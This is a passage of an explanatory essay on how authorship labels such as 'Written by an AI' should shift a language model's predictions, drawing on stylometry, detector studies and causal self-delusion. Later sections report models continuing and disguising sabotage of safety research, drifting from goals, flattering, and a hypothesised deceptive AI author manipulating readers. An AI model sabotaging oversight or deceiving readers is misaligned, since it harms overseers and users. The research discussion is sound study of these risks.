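| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed, while the model trained without labels usually succeeded. By 25 tokens this disadvantage had disappeared, and the models trained with labels of depth 1 or 3 did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

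Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula, replacing the author with the label. An unlabelled prediction combines the prediction for each possible label with an inference about which label fits the text. A labelled training sequence trains the model to predict from the label but not to infer it, because the label is already there. A model trained with labels should therefore be worse at identifying the grammar but predict well once the grammar is identified. A long prompt makes the grammar easy to identify, so the weakness stops mattering.

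They tested this by training simple classifiers to read the five choices from the models' internal activity. After a five-token prompt, the classifiers performed at about chance on the models trained with labels of depth 3 or 5, and much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed. The results for real text are compatible with this. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, which gives a model plenty of text to work from. Fan and colleagues looked for traces of authorship after 100 tokens of articles by 13 *Guardian* journalists, and found them easiest to read in models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels.

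But the collapse at five tokens is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal losses. If only 7% of a model's randomly sampled completions are grammatical, the model gives grammatical continuations only 7% of its probability, and the true continuation is always one of these. Its total loss over the rest of the sentence must then average at least 2.6 nats more than an ideal predictor's. The model trained without labels had almost the same loss, so it would have to fall equally short in some way that keeps its sentences grammatical. Or the software may have always chosen the most probable token instead of sampling, in which case a small error in the probabilities could make every completion ungrammatical. The scores of 0.07 and 0.00 would then exaggerate how much worse the predictions were.

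### Relying on a label without having an aim

A label can look more influential than it should be when a model infers too little about the author from the text. After the opening that was 50 times as likely to come from an AI, a trusted AI label should add only 0.06 nats to the log-probability of "furthermore". If the model draws no conclusion from the opening, the probability it gives the word without a label stays at 0.016 instead of rising to 0.0378, so the same label adds 0.92 nats.

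This model's labelled prediction is exactly right, so the 0.86 nats by which its shift exceeds the evidential shift come from an error in its unlabelled prediction. If the label had said "Written by you", the excess could easily be mistaken for favouritism. The grammar models show that training can weaken this kind of inference without any favouritism, since these networks have only seen strings of artificial symbols.

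Training can also leave a model making too little use of a label. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent at the top. They then asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, with labels for two countries where the correct answers differ. They scored fixed answers by log-probability and counted a switch if the local answer scored better under both labels. The models with 3 billion parameters switched on 21.4% of 1,700 pairs after ordinary training and 24.1% after training with labels. For the models with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%.

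The correct answer changed in every pair, so an ideal predictor that knew the facts would have switched every time. The models must have missed some switches because they didn't know the facts, and the experiment can't separate these from cases where they failed to use the label. Most of the switching did not depend on the special training, perhaps because models already learn what a country's name implies from ordinary news text. When the researchers left a whole continent out of the training data, the models predicted its news worse with or without labels, so the labels could not make up for the missing text.

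Mukherjee and colleagues suggest testing publication dates in the same way, with questions such as "Who is the president?". *TiMoE* (2025) combines several small models and uses the date as a separate input to switch off those that represent later periods. On questions whose answers change over time, the best versions scored about 3% higher than larger models given the date in the text of the question. The models also differed in many other ways, so the gain may not come from how they received the date.

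### Learned trust in sources

A source label can also affect how much a model learns from a document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" described a queen.

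The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without questions or answers. Afterwards, the model answered questions about a new alias better if the statements about it had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned from the earlier examples which tag was reliable. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in larger models.

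Next they made the tags less reliable. When each tag accompanied true statements half the time, how much the model absorbed a statement depended on whether it fit the answers in the training data, not on its tag. At 95% reliability, the tag mattered more than the answers, and the model absorbed false statements with the trusted tag more than true statements with the distrusted one. The model seems to have relied too much on the tag, since the answers directly contradicted those false statements.

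One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model relies more on statements with the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They used only toy data and left testing on the kind of text that real language models learn from to future work.

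## Passages labelled as written by an AI

A line such as "Written by an AI" can improve a prediction only if AI systems write differently from people. If they wrote alike, the predictions for both authors in the mixture formula would be the same, and naming the author would change nothing. Their writing differs enough that simple counts of words and grammatical forms can show it.

### Grammar, vocabulary and predictability

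Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took human texts of many kinds, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave the first piece to six language models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second piece. Across 8,290 texts, GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("The engineer, leaning over the rail, checked the span") at 5.3 times the human rate (Cohen's d = 1.38, where 0.8 counts as large). It also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as humans, and used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the post-trained versions, so most of this style seems to come from post-training.

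The figure for "camaraderie" can be turned into a label's effect. Take the earlier prior of 0.2 for an AI author, and treat GPT-4o as the only AI. If the human rate is 1 unit, the unlabelled rate is 0.2 × 162 + 0.8 × 1 = 33.2 units. A trusted AI label raises it to 162, a gain of 1.59 nats, and a trusted human label lowers it to 1, a loss of 3.50 nats. (These rates are averages over all contexts. In a story about old soldiers the two authors would probably differ by less.)

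Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 texts by people and by eight openly available models, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories. The AI texts averaged two standard deviations above the human ones in lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They were also one standard deviation higher in entropy, which here means how evenly a passage spreads its use of words, not a predictor's uncertainty about the next token. A simple classifier using 14 such features was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

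Some models were much harder to identify. Accuracy was 98.8% for GPT-OSS-20B but only 79.5% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In a smaller test on two commercial models, accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

AI text is usually more predictable than human text, as one might expect since models write by drawing probable words, but there are exceptions. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten recent models write whole books and measured how well a language model could predict them. Human books averaged 3.45 nats of surprise per token, compared with 2.94 for books by a Claude Sonnet model and 3.70 for books by GPT-4.1. (The researchers report perplexity, which is the exponential of these averages.) Seven of the ten models wrote more predictable books than people did, and the other three wrote less predictable ones.

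Grammatical differences between AI and human text can also change direction. In samples of 25,000 sentences of news text, *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports 1,736 participial clauses from human authors and an average of 1,116 from models. Reinhart and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but the two projects used different models, texts and counting methods. An AI label therefore shouldn't make participial clauses more probable in every case. The right shift depends on the genre and on which AI systems the label is likely to refer to.

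### How much text it takes to tell the authors apart

Each word of a passage gives a little evidence about its author. For the probability that an AI wrote the passage to rise from 0.2 to 0.99, the log odds must increase by 5.98 nats. If each word contributed 0.05 nats on average (an invented figure), this would take about 120 words. A single occurrence of "camaraderie" would contribute up to 5.09 of the 5.98 nats.

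The best detectors work on shorter texts than that. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models from 2025 write counterparts with the same content and similar length. They tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, and reported the probability that each gives a random AI passage a higher score than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the best detector, Pangram, this probability was at least 0.998, even on restaurant reviews and on product reviews of about 80 words. Pangram also did well on passages of under 50 words, while the two other commercial detectors were unsuitable for texts that short. When the documents are all of one kind, grammar alone can be almost conclusive. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) used it to separate AI text, expert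 writing and older student reports with 99.5% accuracy.

A trusted label reduces uncertainty about the text by as much, on average, as the text reduces uncertainty about its author. A classifier's accuracy therefore also sets a minimum on how much the label improves prediction. If AI and human passages are equally common, uncertainty about the author starts at 0.693 nats. A classifier that is right 91.7% of the time leaves at most 0.285 nats of this, so a trusted label must reduce the expected surprise of a whole passage by at least 0.408 nats. For GPT-5.4-mini, which is right 78.6% of the time, the minimum is 0.17 nats. A classifier that made no errors would raise it to the full 0.693.

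If a detector can identify AI writing from 50 words, an ideal predictor that has read those words gains little more from the label, so the label helps mostly at the start of a passage. Real models may benefit for longer, since the models that Imran and colleagues tested drew weaker conclusions from text than Bayes' rule requires.

### Edited text and mixed authorship

Many passages have both a human and an AI author. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human texts in various ways, from correcting grammar to adding detail. The edited texts did not fall between human and AI writing. Fully AI-written text has higher lexical diversity and more even word use than human text, but editing raised diversity only slightly (d = 0.24) and made word use slightly less even (d = −0.28). The largest change was a fall in the share of content words (d = −3.10), which differs little between AI and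 human text.

On the measure where guessing gives 0.5, their classifier scored 0.98 at separating edited texts from fully AI-written ones, but only 0.80 at separating edited texts from human ones. A neural detector designed to find AI editing scored 0.97 at separating edited texts from human ones, so editing does leave traces, but they differ from those in fully AI-written text. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports a similar pattern in one group of creative texts, where lexical diversity scores averaged 191 for AI texts, 97 for human texts and 99 for texts that people wrote with AI help.

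Even light editing by a model can change a text's grammar a lot. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that made only minimal edits cut pronouns by 31–56% and raised adjectives by 40–87%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. So a good predictor needs at least one more author in its mixture, a person with an AI editor. If someone labels a human draft polished by a model "Written by an AI", the label will move the prediction towards the wrong kind of text.

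Some facts about mixed authorship can't be detected from the wording. Amin and colleagues point out that a prompt someone typed looks identical to one they pasted from another model, so a reader can't tell from the words alone how much the person contributed. A label could record such a fact, but it would not help to predict the words, because they would look the same either way.

### Style, stories about AI, and the reason for the label

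The measurements above concern text that AI systems wrote. But the line "Written by an AI" can also introduce other documents, such as a story that a human wrote in a machine's voice. The rest of such a story is best predicted from what people write about AI, including rebellion and the fear of being switched off. The line also makes remarks about honesty or cheating more likely, because somebody had a reason to state who wrote the text.

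These influences can have very different effects on the same prediction. The invented figures below give the probability that the next sentence mentions being switched off:

| Kind of document with the line "Written by an AI" | Share of such documents | Probability of the sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI output | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Human fiction in an AI's voice | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.0150 |
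| Discussion or test of AI authorship | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0166 |

If the probability without a label is 0.0004, the label makes the sentence about 40 times as probable, a gain of 3.73 nats. With the label, 90% of the probability comes from fiction written by people, so a model that brings up its own shutdown whenever the label appears may not care about the subject. If the label appeared only on real AI output, the gain would be 0.92 nats.

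An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate these influences. They gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a short article that ended with a statement that the writer was an AI. When the researchers asked for the author directly under the title, the model named "Sophia" instead. They suggest that the model may have detected that its article sounded like AI output, or that a statement of authorship so late in an article mostly occurs when the author is an AI. Its post-training may also have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The example is only an anecdote, because the researchers could not reproduce the article later.

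### Outdated ideas of AI writing

A predictor learns what AI text looks like from documents that existed before its training ended. Those documents can't include its own output or the output of later models.

In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) studied AI texts of about 300 to 500 words and found that models had recognisable habits in word choice and grammar, often shared within a model family. Classifiers that learned these habits worked just as well on new topics but missed far more AI text from unfamiliar models. Those models are now obsolete, but Shetty and colleagues found the same weakness with recent ones. Methods for identifying which model wrote a book lost up to 70% of their performance when that model was missing from the training data, even when there was plenty of data on other models.

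The open-source detector in Jabarian and Imas's tests is an extreme case. It was trained to recognise AI writing using the output of GPT-2, a model released in 2019. On news articles it scored between 0.40 and 0.47, which is worse than guessing. It tended to rate human articles as more machine-like than articles by GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini.

A text predictor with outdated information about AI writing could respond to an AI label by adjusting its predictions in the wrong direction. Suppose older systems wrote "furthermore" with probability 0.04, people write it with probability 0.01, and current systems write it with probability 0.005. A predictor whose only AI training text came from older systems will raise its probability for the word under an AI label when it should lower it. If a current system wrote the passage, the predictor's log-probability for "furthermore" will be 2.08 nats too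 high. The prediction is reasonable given the training data, so the error is not evidence of a motive. A researcher who estimates the evidential shift from current AI text has to allow for such errors before attributing a discrepancy to self-interest.

### When excellent work points to an AI author

The quality of a passage can also be evidence about its author. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a powerful text predictor to produce research. The user writes the heading of an excellent paper, perhaps dated some years in the future, and the predictor writes the rest. The text it produces depends on who it infers the author to be.

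They give two reasons why the predictor will increasingly infer that an AI wrote a passage. First, AI text is becoming more common, which raises the probability that an AI wrote any given document. According to an estimate cited in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of AI modification by early 2024. Second, AI systems are improving, so high quality is becoming stronger evidence of an AI author. They give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would most likely have been outstanding humans, but by 2022 an AI would almost certainly have played it.

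This is Bayes' rule with quality as the evidence. If a paper from the given date is as likely to be by an AI as by a human, and an AI paper is ten times as likely to reach the required quality, the odds of an AI author are 10 to 1, or 91%. The probability for other priors and advantages is:

| Probability of an AI author before considering quality | AI 10 times as likely to reach the quality | 100 times | 1,000 times |
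|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio between the AI and human rates matters here. If AIs reach the quality ten times as often as humans, it makes no difference whether humans reach it once in a hundred papers or once in a million.

If a paper's date and quality already lead a predictor to assign a 91% probability to AI authorship, an explicit AI label should add little information, raising the paper's log-probability by at most 0.10 nats. A trusted label naming a human could raise it by up to 2.40 nats, since it goes against the predictor's estimate.

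A predictor may also treat a future date as false. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers weakly favour the view that the model treated text from the future as fiction. If so, the most likely author of a paper dated 2050 would be someone today pretending to write in 2050, and the paper might be no better than today's research.

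### Steering the prediction towards human authors

A predictor may still treat an AI as the more likely author of a paper with a human name on it. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that an AI wrote the paper before the byline is considered, and a human byline appears on 90% of human papers and 10% of AI papers. The byline divides the odds by 9, which leaves a 53% probability that the author is an AI. False human bylines do exist. Shetty and colleagues describe a trade in low-quality AI-written books designed to deceive customers, and sellers have a reason to lie when readers prefer text labelled as human.

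Hubinger and colleagues mostly try to give the predictor evidence about the world the paper comes from. The prompt might include news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that a nuclear war has set back civilisation but spared some researchers. If nobody could have built a powerful AI, a human must have written the paper.

This plan's weakness is that a prompt can contain only reports of a disaster, and a powerful AI that already existed could have faked them. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI existing, and 1 in 10,000 to a real disaster that would produce these reports. If the AI would be certain to fake exactly these reports, the odds are again about 10 to 1 that an AI faked them. More dramatic reports make the odds worse, because a real disaster becomes less likely while the probability of a hidden AI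 stays the same.

Training the predictor only on older data would help, since it would then give less probability to a powerful AI already existing. But this would discard much of the data. A model trained on recent data could be used to predict an imaginary past, but its training data would show that the events in the prompt never happened, so it might treat the prompt as fiction.

Developers could also try to remove all AI output from the training data, hoping the predictor learns never to expect any, however often people mention AI. Any AI text the filter missed would contradict this lesson. Pangram's results suggest that developers could catch most fully AI-written text, but edited text is harder to catch. Even perfect filtering might not be enough, because an AI could persuade people to write particular things.

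Another approach is to divide the research into small pieces that people could plausibly complete in a short time, and to run many predictions in parallel. The user could not simply feed the results into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight would be strong evidence that an AI wrote it. The risk also accumulates: if each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a dangerous AI author, 100 runs will predict one on average.

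Their most modest proposal is to ask the predictor for less. A user would try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the results no longer improve, since a more demanding prompt would then only make an AI author more likely. This keeps the predictor in the range where people are plausible authors, but it gives up any work that no human society could produce. They also consider accepting an AI author and writing a prompt that describes a world in which developers built their AI systems by safe methods. They regard this mainly as a backstop, because the user would have to know which methods are safe.

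### Accurate predictions that nobody wants

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an accurate prediction can be harmful. Suppose a prompt introduces a full solution, dated one year from now, to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The predictor may treat a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers as the most likely author, and write accordingly. This can happen even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and has no goal of deceiving anyone. They point out that nobody should trust even a human who was doing their best to write what a malicious AI would write. The training data doesn't have to contain any real text by such an AI, as long as the predictor takes into account that one could exist.

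Inferring that an AI wrote the paper is sound when AIs are sufficiently better at such work. Inferring that the AI is also malicious is less secure, because it depends on how the predictor models future AI systems, and that model may draw partly on fiction. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that a predictor would imitate a superintelligent author imperfectly. They still assume in their planning that reading such a text is always fatal. This seems a reasonable precaution, but it is a much stronger claim than their argument about authorship supports.

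If a model's writing turns manipulative under an AI label, that may be a good reason not to use the model, but the change could still be exactly the evidential shift. The size of the change alone doesn't show whether it is. With the invented figures for sentences about being switched off, the correct rise is 3.73 nats, and a predictor that raised the log-probability by only 2 nats would be less accurate. If labelled and unlabelled documents praised AI equally often, even a rise of 0.2 nats for praise of AI would need an explanation.

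## Text the predictor has just produced itself

By the end of a long reply, a chat model is predicting from text that is largely its own. The calculations for two authors treated the visible text as an observation that gives evidence about the author who wrote it and whatever that author knew. But words that the predictor has just sampled reflect only the information it already had.

### The prize and the frog

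Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to show what can go wrong. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

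The model predicts the expert's games well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert chooses box 1, the model predicts the prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model plays the game itself. It samples a box from its own prediction, which is the same as tossing a coin, and gets box 1. In every recorded game the chosen box held the prize, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model has treated its own action as evidence about the world.

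Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box chosen. Conditioning on the choice gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a = 1) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a = 1)\,P(\theta \mid a = 1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

Intervening, which is written with the symbol "do", gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a = 1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

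Only the weights on $\theta$ differ. Conditioning on the choice updates the probability of its cause, while intervening sets the choice from outside and leaves that probability unchanged. In the expert's games, the prize's location is a hidden common cause, or confounder, that determines both the expert's choice and the contents of the chosen box. When the model chooses by sampling, the location still determines the contents but no longer affects the choice.

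*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, but would learn nothing about either by turning it on themselves.

The records alone can't show which treatment is correct. If choosing a box made the prize appear in it, the records would look the same, but the model would be right to predict the prize with certainty.

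### When failure looks like success

The error can build up over a longer game. Ortega and colleagues describe five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best.

Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. This result is a third as likely if lever 3 is the best one as it is otherwise, so the odds that lever 3 is best should be divided by three. But a model that conditions on its own pull as if an expert had made it also multiplies the odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best. Together, the two factors double the odds, so the probability that lever 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 when it should fall to 0.08.

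Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each model. The model that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong lever in two of its runs. The model that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three.

Language models sometimes do something similar. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed attempt from the prompt leaves the agent no failed command to copy, but also removes the information about what went wrong. This copying may not come from the same inference as in the lever game, since language models also tend to repeat sentences simply because they are in the prompt.

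### An expert's sentence and the predictor's own

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to a bridge's east pier being cracked, and an engineer who has inspected the pier reports its condition correctly 95% of the time. If the engineer writes "The east pier is cracked", the probability of a crack rises to 0.95, but if the predictor samples the same sentence while generating a report, the probability should stay at 0.5.

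The sentence still indicates how the report will go on, whoever wrote it. With invented figures for the continuation:

| What the predictor has to predict | The engineer wrote the sentence | The predictor sampled it |
|---|---|---|
| The report goes on to recommend repairs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The pier is cracked | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A trusted label reading "You made this sentence up" should therefore lower the log-probability of a crack by 0.64 nats and leave the prediction about repairs unchanged. Here the label "you" justifies a large shift away from what the predictor itself wrote.

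If the aim is only to produce a typical engineer's report, conditioning on the sampled sentences is the right method, because sampling each sentence given all the earlier ones produces whole reports with the correct probabilities. Likewise, "I opened box 1 and found the prize" is a typical account of the expert's game. Problems arise when the text has to match something outside it, such as the state of the actual pier or what a user already knows.

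Ortega and colleagues give an example in which a person supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. When the model predicts the fourth word, it should treat its own word as part of the text, but should not use it to infer what the person knows or intends. Their paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food AI says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects this to tacos and the AI agrees, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

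*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model guessing that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. Once the guess is in the text, the model may treat it as established and add further false details.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with randomly chosen wrong answers already in place as the assistant's earlier replies. These answers contained no information about which option was correct, yet more than 75% of the models' incorrect choices repeated a mistake from the prompt. The models also spread their answers less widely over the options, even when the planted answers were correct. The result fits self-delusion, but it might also occur because speakers in ordinary text tend to stand by what they have said, as some models do with their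 earlier answers.

A real model's own words can be useful evidence to it when they preserve something it would otherwise lack. If it worked out a sum over several lines, the last line contains a result that it may not be able to compute in one step. If it summarised a document that has since dropped out of the prompt, the summary is evidence about the document.

### Training on both kinds of signal

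As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model differently on what it observes and on what it does. For an observation, such as the contents of a box, the model predicts the outcome, and training penalises it more the lower the probability it gave to the actual outcome. They call this factual teaching.

At each action step, the model predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action, which is added to the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done there, and training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the correction concerns an action that the model may not have taken. Since the model's own actions in these histories do not depend on the hidden facts, the model learns not to infer those facts from them. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model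 trained to convergence treats its past actions as interventions.

The model has to distinguish the parts of the history it produced from the rest. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed word and the same word produced by the model as two different symbols. With three words that can each take two values, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. In a chat, the marker that opens the Assistant's turn can partly distinguish the model's own text, but it fails for a prefill, which is text in that turn that the model didn't produce.

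This method requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes, which a collection of existing documents cannot do. If the expert in a recorded game chose box 1 and the model chooses box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record may begin with box 2, but the prize may have been in a different place in that game. More records don't help, because the hidden cause affected all of them. Ortega and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

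Douglas and colleagues show that a model does not need the expert if it can try its actions and see the results. They trained a small model on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied and were known only to the experts. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches, so it predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses.

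The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with failures marked as failures. The divergence between the predicted and actual chances of opening the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the divergence fell mainly because the model stopped overestimating its chances. Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training on a language model's own replies may help in a similar way, though they tested only small models on games.

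The same kind of training can correct a model's predictions about who will write the rest of the text. In another example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time however the game continues, and anything else loses. A model trained on random players, and then asked for the moves of a winner, starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, because random players who start with a diamond usually pick a heart later and lose. But this model would always follow a first diamond with two more and win, so it should always start with a diamond. If developers repeatedly retrain it on its own winning games, the probability of a diamond on the first turn rises to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on towards 1.

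Conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when there is no hidden common cause, for example when the model is given the prize's location before it chooses. The predictions are also nearly the same when the rest of the prompt reveals almost everything the expert knew. A model summarising a document that is still in its prompt should therefore be much less prone to self-delusion than one recalling a fact about an obscure paper.

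### Showing a model its own bad behaviour

A model's response to its own past can also indicate whether it is closer to a predictor or to an agent. Hubinger suggests looking at how it responds to information about what AI systems usually do. Telling the model how most helpful AIs act in a situation should change the behavior of a predictor of helpful AIs more than that of an agent trying to help, although the agent may also learn something from what others do. The model also has to treat the information as true, so the test is better for comparing models than for classifying a single one.

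A predictor also differs from a single agent because it averages over many possible authors. Suppose 1% of deceptive AIs would fall for a certain trap. A predictor imitating deceptive AIs in general should always give the revealing behaviour some extra probability, but a single deceptive agent would usually show no change, because it would probably be one of the 99% that don't fall for the trap.

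Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez suggested the simpler test of giving a model a prompt full of examples of its own bad behaviour. A predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad character and continue the behaviour, while an agent that wants to act well should behave well regardless of its past.

Suppose a predictor gives a 2% chance that the Assistant in a transcript is a bad character, who misbehaves on 80% of turns, and a 98% chance that it is a good one, who misbehaves on 1%. The predicted chance of misbehaviour on the next turn is 3% at first, 50% after one bad turn and 79% after two. An agent with good aims should stay near its usual rate of misbehaviour even after a bad turn.

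The test has at least two problems. An agent with bad aims would also continue, so continuing doesn't show that a model is a predictor. A predictor might also pass the test. If post-training has included many transcripts in which the Assistant recovers from a bad start, recovery is the accurate prediction. And a predictor trained to treat the Assistant's turns as interventions would infer nothing from them about the Assistant's hidden character, so its prediction would stay at 3%.

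### What happened when researchers tried it

Experiments close to this test have given mixed results. *History Anchors* (2026) had models choose an action after a history of three harmful ones. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did not choose an unsafe action in any of 100 scenarios. When one added sentence asked for behaviour consistent with the history, they chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

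*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar result with a prompt containing risky financial advice. The rate of broader misbehaviour was 0% under a neutral framing and 54.3% when the prompt invited the model to continue in the same way. When the advice was safe, the rate was 0% under both framings.

In both experiments, the results with neutral prompts count against a simple predictor like the one in the calculation, which would have continued without being asked. The results with the request for consistency don't help decide between the two views, because an agent may follow the request as an instruction and a predictor may treat it as evidence about how the transcript continues.

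AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave four Claude models histories in which earlier actions had begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the models began sabotage unprompted in a separate evaluation, so the history probably had some effect on the three that continued. Mythos Preview often tried to disguise the sabotage it continued. A good prediction of a saboteur's next step would also include concealment, so the disguise alone doesn't point to an agent.

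Mistakes make a cleaner test than harmful actions, because an agent trying to get an answer right has no reason to repeat an error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, looking up each new number in a list they had been given. The researchers edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the 100th turn. More errors in the history made the models less accurate, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models did well with a long history of correct answers, so its length was not the main problem.

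Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they could reason in writing before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success rather than a likely continuation, or that thinking about each turn afresh may have reduced the influence of earlier turns. If the second explanation is right, the models could avoid the effect without aiming for success any more than before.

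*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) compared histories from another model with a model's own. In a simulated trading task, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its instruction to maximise profit, and newer models then continued from its history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started afresh. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instruction.

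In a further experiment, each model spent 15 steps pursuing profit before the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The models had produced this history themselves, but their earlier behaviour was not bad, because it followed the instructions they had at the time. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) also finds that models are sometimes more likely to refuse, invent facts or flatter if they have already done so.

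A model could give a mixed result without being partly an agent. It might be a predictor that is very confident that the Assistant behaves well, and a longer bad history should eventually change its behaviour. It might also copy its past answers when it responds at once but not when it reasons first. An experimenter could vary the number of bad turns and put the same turns under another speaker's name. A predictor's response should grow with the number of bad turns and mostly disappear when they are under another name, while a good agent's behaviour should hardly change in either case. A model that responded equally to both names would probably be copying the words without using the label.

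### Predicting a token that the predictor will choose

Self-delusion is a mistake about the world, but there is a separate problem when a predictor has to predict itself. In existing text, the true frequencies determine the best prediction. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p$ is the prediction, the expected surprise is

$$-\sum_v q_v \ln p_v = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth and is zero only when they are equal. The predictor can't change $H(q)$, so its best choice is $p = q$.

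If the software draws the next token from the prediction $p$, then $p$ is the true distribution, whatever the predictor outputs. The divergence is therefore always zero, and the expected surprise is $H(p)$. Every prediction is perfectly calibrated, meaning that each token appears as often as predicted, so accuracy is no longer a reason to prefer one prediction over another.

For the bridge sentence, the prediction that gave "correct" a probability of 0.5 had an entropy of 1.04 nats, and the one that gave it 0.9 had an entropy of 0.39 nats. A predictor that sampled its next word from either prediction would have an average surprise equal to that prediction's entropy. If it were certain of the next word, its average surprise would be 0.

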